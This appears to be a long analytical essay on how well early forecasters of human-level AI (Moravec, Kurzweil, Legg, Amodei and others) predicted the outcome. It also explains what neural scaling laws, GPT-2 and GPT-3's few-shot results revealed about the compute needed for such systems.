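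In the same exchange Moravec sketched a small model. If a researcher starts with a 100-MIPS workstation and computing power per dollar doubles every year, the required 100 million MIPS arrives in about year 20. If the field fired all but ten of its thousand researchers and bought each of those ten a supercomputer, the hardware would be ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, and Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for how the number of successful trials depends on people and machines. So even the most committed believer in raw power thought that people still had many discoveries to make. Moravec was right about the importance of computing power, but he did not expect one simple network to be enough, and he said that more specialised ways of learning seemed "much superior" to neural networks for robots.

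Kurzweil had already settled on 2020 for the hardware and 2029 for human-level intelligence in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Even his lower figure from 2005 is about 300 times what the 2020 graphics card could do, so his hardware date was clearly too early. He expected brain scans to supply the algorithms, but they have contributed very little to language models. His 2029 date is still open. In 2002 he publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029.

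### Legg's dated forecasts

Legg's forecast is the easiest of the group to score because he gave a full probability distribution. In 2009 he was a researcher in London, and the next year he co-founded DeepMind. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. After working out his beliefs more carefully, he still considered 2025 the most likely single year, but his average was 2028, and he was 90 percent confident of a date between 2018 and 2036.

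He extrapolated the speed of the fastest supercomputers and expected about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine that year, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ on the same benchmark, and the American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. An error of two years is very good for an extrapolation over more than a decade.

However, Legg did not think hardware would be enough. He wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms". Branwen later described DeepMind's outlook using this post's remark about compute as a tool for finding algorithms. Legg thought neuroscience had shown that the brain contains a fairly sensible design for an AGI, with a well-understood system for learning from rewards. He considered the cortex the hard part, and guessed that within ten years one of several lines of machine learning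 research, such as deep belief networks, would produce something that could take its place. The transformer did arrive within ten years, but it was not on his list and did not come from copying the cortex.

dw2blog's *Halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009) reports a talk in which Legg described how the last step might go. Many groups would be working on brain-like designs, some would get promising results on machines doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and one of them would be given time on a machine a thousand times faster. Superintelligence might then appear suddenly. This was a prediction that scale would finish the job once people had nearly the right algorithm.

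Carl Shulman objected in a comment on Legg's post that many people with similar knowledge disagreed, so a 90 percent range only eighteen years wide needed special justification. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and trends in computing had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that his sample was probably biased. Shulman's objection seems to have been right. In a 2011 interview, Legg gave 2028 as his 50 percent date and 2050 as his 90 percent date, a much longer tail than his earlier range allowed.

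At the end of 2011 he added a nearer-term forecast that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate networks had learned rudimentary versions of these abilities, but nobody had combined them. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato came close. It was a single network that could caption images, chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm.

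In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen recalled in 2024 that Legg had predicted a first generalist system around 2019, "human-ish agents" around 2025 and AGI by 2030. The 2019 date matches the 2011 forecast. But in 2009 Legg gave 2025 as the likeliest year for human-level AGI itself, so Branwen's version fits the events of 2025 slightly better than the written one does. Legg has also changed what the 2028 date refers to. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now applies it to an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and expects AGI covering the whole range of human cognition three to six years later.

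### Trusting methods that learn

At a machine learning conference in Montreal in December 2014, Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, presented a neural network for translating between languages. He argued that human neurons are slow, so whatever a person does in a tenth of a second can involve only a few steps in sequence, and a large network with ten layers should therefore be able to do it too. He concluded that a very large network trained on a very large dataset was guaranteed to succeed.

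This was a bold claim, but it covered only tasks that people do almost instantly and for which someone has collected plenty of examples. It barely addressed problems that take a person an hour, and it included no date for general intelligence. It held up well on its own subject, since Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. By the summer of 2019, when GPT-2 was already out, Sutskever was speaking more generally, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* reprints his remark "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things."

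In his AI safety essay *Prosaic AI alignment* (November 2016), Christiano considered the possibility that people would build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. A large neural network might reproduce the quick parts of human thought, and simple additions such as memory and some form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) might supply the rest. He called this prosaic AGI. If it was a real possibility, he argued, researchers could start studying how to make such systems do what people want, because they would resemble existing ones.

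Christiano needed only to show that prosaic AGI was plausible enough to prepare for, so his essay doesn't estimate how much compute it would need and is hard to prove wrong. The essay did lead to a method for training networks on human judgements of their behaviour, which he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. Someone who assumed that AGI needed unknown ideas would have had less reason to work on such a method in 2016.

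Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019, a month after GPT-2. Looking back over seventy years of AI research, he found that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning that could use far more computation later did better. He advised researchers to work instead on methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

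*The Bitter Lesson* is about which research lasts. It gives no date for AGI and does not claim that anyone has found the right learning method. People often cite it in support of scaling up language models, but Sutton evidently thinks developers are scaling the wrong thing. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed him the year before, described him as unconvinced by large language models. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel paraphrased Sutton's objection that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and special practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

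### What Amodei and OpenAI remember of 2017

Amodei worked at OpenAI until he left to co-found the AI company Anthropic. His early views are harder to check. Around 2017 he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and outsiders know it mainly from his own descriptions. As he told Patel in 2026, it claimed that clever new techniques matter very little compared with a short list of factors, of which he thought there had been seven:

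1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long the training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or earning a reward
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers in a large network stable enough for training to work

Amodei said he had written about AI in general, including robotics and game-playing, rather than language models in particular. The list is also less purely about compute than its title implies. Finding a good objective or keeping training stable can take a lot of ingenuity, so a defender could count many later inventions as improvements to one of the seven factors. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, although it did help OpenAI's researchers decide where to focus their effort.

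The document's date is also uncertain. Amodei told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it down, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he said that GPT-1 was what really convinced him about language, since a model trained to predict text needed only a little extra training to do many other tasks. He had already seen that result if he wrote the document in mid-2018, but if he wrote it in 2017, he was generalising from speech recognition and games.

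Amodei traced the idea to 2014, when he joined the Chinese company Baidu to work on speech recognition. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, and the results improved consistently. At first he assumed this was specific to speech. Sutskever, whom he met shortly before OpenAI started, told him that the models "just want to learn". Over the next few years, Amodei saw the same pattern in the video game Dota and in robotics. He called his start at Baidu something like beginner's luck, because his job was to build the best system he could, whereas an academic would have had to invent something new.

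Looking back on 2019, he put his confidence at about 50 percent, which he says was far higher than almost anyone else's. He also said that after GPT-3 he was unsure whether making models bigger was the best way forward, and wondered whether adding other kinds of training would be more efficient.

In a 2024 post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI wrote that in early 2017 it realised AGI would need vast amounts of compute, began calculating how much, and understood that this would cost billions of dollars a year. It published this while Musk was suing it for abandoning its non-profit mission, so it had a motive to stress how much money it had needed. But its actions support the account. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investment, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* interprets as the consequence of betting on scale without a rich parent like Google.

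There is also one piece of public evidence from the time, *AI and Compute*, which Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in May 2018. It showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months since 2012. This curve measured only the compute developers used. Baidu researchers published curves relating compute to a model's error in 2017, as did Amodei and his colleagues in January 2020.

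### How the forecasts did

| Who and when | Record | Commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Published | Human-equivalent power for $1 million by about 1986 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Moravec, 1991 | Published | Reptile-like robots possible after a decade of faster computers | Late by his own later ratings |
| Moravec, 1998 | Published | 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 in the 2020s | About right for hardware |
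| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Published | About 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 by 2020; human-level AI in 2029 | Hardware about 300 times short; 2029 still open |
| Legg, 2009 | Published | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020; AGI most likely in 2025, 90 percent range 2018 to 2036 | Hardware two years late; range still open |
| Sutskever, 2014 | Public talk | Big networks with big datasets succeed at quick tasks | Held up well; no date for AGI |
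| Christiano, 2016 | Published | AGI without fundamentally new ideas is plausible | Looks stronger now; no date to score |
| Amodei, 2017 or 2018 | Internal, recalled later | A few scalable factors matter far more than new techniques | Broadly successful; original not public |
| OpenAI, 2017 | Recalled in 2024 | AGI needs vast compute, costing billions a year | Spending did reach that level |
| Sutton, 2019 | Published | General methods that use computation win in the long run | Held up well; no date or amount |

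None of these people said in advance what a model of GPT-3's size would be able to do. Branwen asked in *The Scaling Hypothesis* whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the scale they did, and answered "Not that I know of." He had not expected them himself. He had been sceptical of the idea that scale would suffice since he became interested in AI in 2004, and by early 2020 he suspected that the gains from scale were starting to run out as models approached 100 billion parameters.

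In the 2024 interview he said he changed his mind gradually during the 2010s, as neural networks spread from one task to another, and then completely when he saw how well GPT-3 learned from examples in its prompt. Patel introduced him as one of the first people to see the scaling of language models coming. That is fair if it refers to 2020, when few others took GPT-3 so seriously. But his case is better evidence of how a sceptic responded to GPT-3 than of anyone's ability to predict it.

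### Picking the winners afterwards

A list of people who turned out to be right is weak evidence that they knew something, because it leaves out the people who were wrong. Suppose sixty people choose dates for AGI at random between 2020 and 2100, and it arrives in 2030. On average, seven or eight of them will be off by five years or less. Anyone who interviews only those seven or eight will hear a convincing theory from each.

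Surveys from the time give some idea of how common early dates were. AI Impacts (2018) reports that nearly half of 60 participants at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence expected it before 2030, so Legg's 2028 was not unusual in those circles. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that 21 attendees at the 2009 conference in the same series gave a median date of 2040 for a machine that passes a Turing test. When the organisers asked them to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding (or $1 billion, in copies with a misprint), their dates changed by only a few years. Many people who expected AI early apparently did not think that money for enormous computers would make much difference.

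Some bets on scale failed. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people write down what everyone knows, one logical statement at a time. It grew to about 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The number of statements grew along a fairly smooth exponential curve, on course to reach 100 million in 2032, which was hoped to match what a typical person knows. Someone in 1990 who believed that more of the same would eventually produce intelligence could have chosen Cyc as easily as neural networks. Even at OpenAI, some bets on scale went badly. It closed its robotics team in 2021, saying that it lacked the data.

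When someone makes several forecasts, later readers can choose which ones to cite. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) reprints a passage in which the AI researcher Samuel Albanie says that Moravec had the right theory fifty years ago. In it, Albanie praises the 1976 essay and cites the 1998 prediction about the 2020s, but does not mention that the essay expected human equivalence within about ten years. Both forecasts came from the same method, so anyone judging it has to count both.

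These forecasters still deserve some credit. Moravec and Legg published their calculations, so readers can see that their hardware estimates were good for the right reasons and that they largely just hoped the algorithms would follow. Moravec also noticed in 1998 that faster machines were allowing learning to replace hand-written rules, an observation most forecasters of the time did not build on. Sutskever and Amodei helped to build large models before anyone knew whether they would work, which is better evidence of what they believed than a later interview, even without the original document. But they helped make their own predictions come true, and a forecaster without a laboratory could not have counted on someone spending the money.

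They could not supply a value for R, the compute requirement. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is a speed for running a mind, and the later believers in learning gave no number. Even Amodei, who had curves to work from by 2020, told Patel that they predict a model's average error very precisely but not when it will learn arithmetic or programming, much as a climate average can't be used to predict the weather on a particular day. A forecaster who read all of this in 2015 or 2016 would have had good reason to put some probability on existing methods being enough, but would have had to spread it over a very wide range of compute.

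## What scaling curves, GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed

To narrow that range, someone had to train the same kind of model at many sizes and record how quickly its errors fell. Researchers had done this for years before GPT-3 and found that the gains from scale were small but surprisingly regular.

### Error curves before the large language models

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research trained several simple programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". They used up to a billion words of text, while most earlier work on the problem had used about a million. All the programs were still improving at a billion words, and some overtook others as the amount of text grew. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers might do better to spend their money on collecting text than refining algorithms.

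Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for the same effect in neural networks. They worked at Baidu, where Amodei had noticed the effect in speech recognition a few years earlier. They tested six networks in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they drew random subsets of a large dataset, each about twice the size of the last, until the largest was a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. Then they searched for the network size that did best on each subset. The project took roughly fifty years of processor time, spread over many graphics chips.

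In every field the error followed a power law:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, and α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The exponent β is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the less each extra example helps. Statistical theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, but the measured values lay between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data. For German-to-English translation the exponent was about −0.128, so halving the error would take about 225 times as much data. At −0.07 it would take about 20,000 times as much.

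Better network designs lowered α but barely changed β. By this formula, a design that made a tenth fewer translation errors helped slightly more than doubling the data, however much data there was to begin with. In the arrival equation, such a design would raise the efficiency term A without changing how steeply error falls with further scaling. Hestness and colleagues also expected every curve to flatten eventually, because no model can predict the noise in its data.

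*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), a sequel from the same group, extrapolated the curves to error rates that experts regarded as ambitious targets. It estimated that reaching them would take 33 to 971 times more data and networks 6.6 to 456 times larger. A forecaster needs a calculation like this to get a value for R. But these targets concerned single tasks, such as transcribing speech, and did not indicate what else a network might learn along the way. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) went further by predicting error from dataset size and network size together.

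None of these curves showed how much compute developers would use. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months, growing more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2017. The largest run on its chart was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, at about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's training run in 2020 was enormous for a language model, but as *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out, it used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the trend had continued, the record would have risen several hundredfold by then.

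### GPT-2 and tasks without task training

In February 2019 OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues then gave it zero-shot tests, which are tasks it had not been trained for, presented without any solved examples.

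The trick is to make a task look like something that occurs in ordinary text. To get a summary, for example, the researchers pasted in a news article and added "TL;DR:", which people write online before the short version of a long post.

GPT-2 did best at predicting text, the task closest to its training. It set new records on seven of eight standard tests, though it had not trained on any of those datasets. Its other results were uneven. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a reading comprehension test. That was respectable for a model with no training on the task, but by 2020 the best specialised systems scored more than 35 points higher. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, it got 4 percent right. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations from French to English scored 11.5 on BLEU,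 a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while the best systems that had learned without paired texts scored about 33. Even that French score was surprising, because OpenAI had tried to filter out all non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

The case for taking GPT-2 seriously came from comparing it with its smaller versions, since a forecaster in 2019 could reasonably have dismissed these scores on their own. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes, the smallest about a twelfth the size of the largest, and the larger ones generally did better. Even the largest had not learned all it could from its training text. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), this steady improvement with size motivated OpenAI to build a model a hundred times larger.

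### What an exponent near 0.05 means

OpenAI measured the trend before spending the money. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported on transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

Their measure was the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 100 percent and 4.6 if it was 1 percent. The average over a long text is the model's loss in nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A model with a loss of L is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among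 e^L equally likely tokens, and e^L is called its perplexity.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted three power laws, each for the case where nothing else holds the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days

The third law applies when developers choose the best model size for each compute budget. Its exponent of 0.05 means that doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4 percent and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much compute. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, that would take between eight and nine years. Returns diminish sharply, but the loss followed the same curve across eight orders of magnitude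 of compute.

With the number of parameters fixed, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. The type of network mattered more than its shape. LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. So at least one recent idea, the transformer, did help, because it made better use of a long stretch of preceding text, and GPT-3's most surprising results would depend on this ability.

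OpenAI also used the laws to work out how to spend a larger budget. For every tenfold increase in compute, the model should grow about fivefold and the text about twofold. The model should grow faster because larger models learn more from each token, so they need less text to reach a given loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this split seems to contradict the exponents, since the loss falls faster with data than with parameters. OpenAI followed this advice for GPT-3, but DeepMind revised it in 2022 in favour of more text.

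Kaplan and colleagues knew their laws could not hold forever. If developers followed their advice, data would grow so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually drop below the lowest loss possible with so little data. The two curves cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten either way. The researchers guessed that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

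They also warned that "smooth improvements in language model loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this with economic growth, where a steady overall rise doesn't show which inventions are behind it.

### GPT-3's place on the curve

Brown, Mann and colleagues presented GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, and called the largest GPT-3. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the main design change was a pattern of attention in some layers that needed less computation. Most of the training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of the final training run at about $5 million.

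The curve that the researchers fitted to this family of models was

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

with C again in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give a loss of about 1.73. The January law, which rested on models no larger than GPT-2, gives about 1.76 for the same compute. The two formulas used different test texts, so the match is partly luck, but Brown and colleagues also found at most a slight departure from the earlier trend after extending it by two orders of magnitude.

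With a thousand times more compute, or 3.64 million petaflop/s-days, the formula gives 1.24, a drop of 28 percent. This second figure is less reliable than the first, because that much compute is a few hundred times beyond the point where Kaplan's group expected their laws to fail.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* uses the same two figures to argue for further scaling, but its comparison with GPT-2 mixes units. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, while the 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was about 25 percent, and even that is a rough estimate because the two models were tested on different texts.

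The correction strengthens Branwen's argument. He asked what cutting the loss by another 30 percent could bring if halving it had already brought so much. In consistent units, the next thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three ways. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction or a question. A one-shot test adds one solved example, and a few-shot test adds as many as fit, usually between 10 and 100. The researchers called the few-shot approach "in-context learning." The model's parameters stay fixed in all three tests, whereas fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, changes them by training the model further on thousands of examples of a task.

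A GPT-3 prompt for a test called LAMBADA shows how few-shot prompting works. In this test, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, which it can do only by using the earlier sentences. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word should end the sentence, so the few-shot prompt turns the passages into fill-in-the-blank puzzles. One is a short story in which Alice is friends with Bob and goes to visit her friend, with a blank for the last word, followed by an arrow and the answer "Bob". More solved puzzles follow, and then one about George, who has bought a ball, a glove and one more piece of baseball equipment. The prompt ends at the arrow after this puzzle, and the model has to supply the answer.

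The network receives the whole prompt as a single text of at most 2,048 tokens. A transformer's attention layers let its calculation for each position use every earlier position. In this prompt, every arrow so far has exactly one word after it, which completes the story before the arrow. A network that has become good at continuing patterns will therefore give a high probability to a word like "bat". The parameters stay the same, so nothing carries over to the next prompt.

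Given 15 solved puzzles, GPT-3 got 86.4 percent of the LAMBADA passages right, compared with 76.2 percent with none and 68 percent for the best earlier model. The same puzzles lowered the score of the smallest of the eight models from 42.7 to 22 percent.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the eight models, first without examples and then with them. WebQuestions and TriviaQA are sets of factual questions, and the analogies come from an old American college entrance exam.

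| Test | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 0.7 → 2.0 | 15.4 → 55.5 | 76.9 → 100 |
| LAMBADA | 42.7 → 22.0 | 72.5 → 81.3 | 76.2 → 86.4 |
| WebQuestions | 1.8 → 5.5 | 8.2 → 33.5 | 14.4 → 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 4.2 → 7.0 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |
| SAT analogies | 35.6 → 30.5 | 52.7 → 53.5 | 53.7 → 65.2 |

In every row, examples helped the largest model more than the smallest. Brown and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that larger models are better at learning from the prompt. The pattern is less consistent between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The benefit of examples grew a lot for analogies, where GPT-3 passed the college applicants' average of 57 percent. But it shrank for addition, where the few-shot score could not exceed 100, and for TriviaQA, where GPT-3 answered many more questions correctly without examples.

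Arithmetic is the most striking case. In the few-shot test, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2, got 4.5 percent of two-digit sums right. The score rose to 12 percent at 6.7 billion parameters, 55 percent at 13 billion, and 100 percent with GPT-3. GPT-3 also got 80 percent of three-digit sums right, compared with less than 10 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model, but it still got about nine in ten five-digit sums wrong.

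GPT-3 could have memorised the answers, so the researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like failed calculations, since it often forgot to carry a one. Other scores are more suspect, because a bug had left some test material in the training text. This included 132 Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that GPT-3 had done so well on. Its score was 2.6 percent lower on the schemas that were certainly not in the training text.

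GPT-3 also clearly failed at some tasks. It did no better than guessing when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could not spell words backwards. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure text prediction would run into limits, and proposed adding images, learning from human judgements and training by reward.

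### Where the surprise lay

GPT-3's loss hardly surprised anyone who had read Kaplan's January paper, but the abilities that came with it did. By the paper's law for model size, going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters should lower the loss by at most about 18 percent. Over the same range, the models went from getting most three-digit addition problems wrong to getting most of them right.

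An ability can appear or fail to appear without visibly moving the loss curve, partly because the loss averages over everything people write. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A reader notices the wrong pronoun at once, but always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, would lower a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Arithmetic is also rare in ordinary text, so it too has little effect on the average.

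The scoring exaggerates how sudden the jump was. The researchers counted a sum as correct only if every digit was right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 45 percent of the time will get about 9 percent of three-digit answers right, and one that gets each digit right 93 percent of the time will get about 80 percent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), and found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved much more smoothly when they gave credit for partly correct answers. This explains the shape of the jump, but nobody had predicted the per-digit accuracy either, and people who want to use a model for sums care about whether the whole answer is right.

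OpenAI's researchers wrote that because the loss improved smoothly with scale, in-context learning might plausibly improve strongly too, and they built GPT-3 partly to find out. This was a hunch about the direction of change, which is weaker than a forecast of what GPT-3 would be able to do. A December 2020 note in *The Scaling Hypothesis* reports that hardly any researchers had publicly predicted which abilities a model ten or a hundred times larger would gain, even with GPT-3 available to study.

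The smooth curve was not certain in advance either. Branwen's doubts in early 2020 rested on models with up to 17 billion parameters. A doubling in size between two of them had raised accuracy on LAMBADA by only 1.5 percent. In April 2020 Bisk and colleagues cited this result in *Experience Grounds Language* and argued that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3's results contradicted this claim a month later, beating the best earlier LAMBADA score by 8 points zero-shot and 18 points few-shot.

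Opinion then shifted quickly. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his follow-up two years later, Branwen recalls that most researchers at first saw a colossal waste of money for moderate benchmark gains. Within half a year, he writes, many were saying they had predicted it all along. Branwen was not a neutral observer, but the absence of dated predictions supports his implication that they had not.

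### Whether GPT-3 was a jump

Some people who knew the models well thought the excitement was overdone. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing in 2020, and set out the case at length in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The complaint was mainly about the evidence. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a 2018 transformer 500 times smaller. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, BERT-Large 69 and the best fine-tuned system 89.

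nostalgebraist drew a dilemma from this. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than prompting could reveal, or 500 times more network had bought hardly any extra intelligence. To find out, researchers would have to train the model on each task and see how well it could do, much as one tests a mouse by putting food at the end of a maze. Prompting is a poor substitute, because a language model's training rewards it for continuing a text plausibly, including texts whose writers make mistakes.

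BERT-Large became good at SuperGLUE by training on about 125,000 examples, and each new task needed its own training. GPT-3 was given 32 examples per task, and the same model did every task. For a forecaster trying to decide whether training on one thing can produce general ability, this is the more important part of the comparison, though it won't impress someone who wants the highest score on one task.

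It is also unclear what the examples do. nostalgebraist pointed out that nobody learns French from a hundred pairs of sentences, so GPT-3 must already have been able to translate. Another pseudonymous writer, janus, had found that without examples GPT-3 often didn't translate at all, and would repeat the French sentence or produce a blank line. When it did translate, the quality seemed about as good as with examples, which suggests that the examples mostly made the request clear.

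Brown and colleagues left the question open and thought the answer differed from task to task. The results on their made-up tasks are harder to explain as mere clarification. In one task, GPT-3 had to remove random punctuation from between the letters of a word. It succeeded 8 percent of the time with only an instruction, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with a hundred. Its training text from the web is unlikely to have contained many such puzzles, though the researchers could not rule this out.

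The scaling hypothesis doesn't depend on the stronger interpretation. If the examples only prompt GPT-3 to use skills it already has, then it acquired translation, trivia and arithmetic as by-products of predicting text, which is what the hypothesis claims. The stronger interpretation would add that a large network can learn skills that its training text hardly contained.

The blogger nostalgebraist had run a chatbot on successively larger models and could barely tell each from the last. Larger models made sense for longer before they broke down, but no step seemed to bring a definite new ability, and most of the advance had already come with the smallest transformers. Arithmetic was the only exception the blogger knew of at the time. A note added in November 2021 mentions early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests by many research groups, in which two of four sample tasks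 also improved abruptly at around 100 billion parameters.

The same essay breaks the case for reaching AGI by scaling language models into four steps. The first three are that the loss will keep falling, that it could fall to the true randomness of text, and that a model that good would have most human abilities. nostalgebraist accepted these and rejected only the fourth, that models become smarter fast enough to matter. The scaling laws are a practical forecast if a noticeable gain takes one more order of magnitude of compute, but a curiosity if it takes a hundred, so the dispute was about R. nostalgebraist expected larger models to be useful but banal, and to stay weak at abstract reasoning. That forecast failed, since later language models became very good at mathematics and programming, although by then developers were training them on much more than text prediction.

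In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano published a long exchange on a related question, how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected the quantities that matter to follow their past trends fairly closely. Yudkowsky thought such trends usually concern the wrong quantities. GPT-3 became a test case in the surrounding discussion. People on Christiano's side pointed to results on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 36 on it, and GPT-3 had one of 20.5. Someone extrapolating from 2018 would have expected roughly GPT-3's result, perhaps a year or two later.

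Their opponents replied that nobody in 2018 had known what a model with a perplexity of 20 would be able to do. In Go, a forecaster can extrapolate the ratings of the best programs to estimate when they will reach the human champion's rating and start to win. Nobody knew what perplexity a model would need to write computer code or follow instructions. Christiano's defenders answered this fairly too, by pointing out that his side had never predicted that GPT-3 would lack those abilities, so their appearance did not refute its position.

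Both sides described the evidence correctly. Loss showed no jump as compute increased, while few-shot addition accuracy rose steeply with model size, with intermediate models scoring 12 and 55 percent. People who used only OpenAI's flagship models skipped those intermediate models and went from one that could hardly add to one that could. When model size increases a hundredfold between releases, many steep slopes will look like jumps. A forecaster who wants to predict when an ability will appear has to know where on the loss curve it begins, and GPT-3 showed that people did not know this even for addition.

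### From loss to a compute requirement

A few people tried to estimate from the scaling curve how much compute a model would need to match human performance. Branwen made one such estimate in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, though he called it irresponsible. He guessed from scattered benchmarks that GPT-3's prediction error was about twice a human's, which would put human performance at a loss of around 0.86 nats. By the GPT-3 formula, reaching that loss would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

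Because the exponent is small, this figure is very sensitive to the estimate of human prediction error. If humans are really at 1.0 nats instead of 0.86, the requirement falls to about 90,000 times GPT-3's compute, so an error of one-seventh in the target changes R by more than a factor of ten. The calculation also extends the curve far past the point where it is expected to break down. And it assumes that AI has to predict text as well as people do before it can do their work, but GPT-3 had already overtaken college applicants on analogies when its prediction error was, if Branwen's guess was right, twice that of humans.

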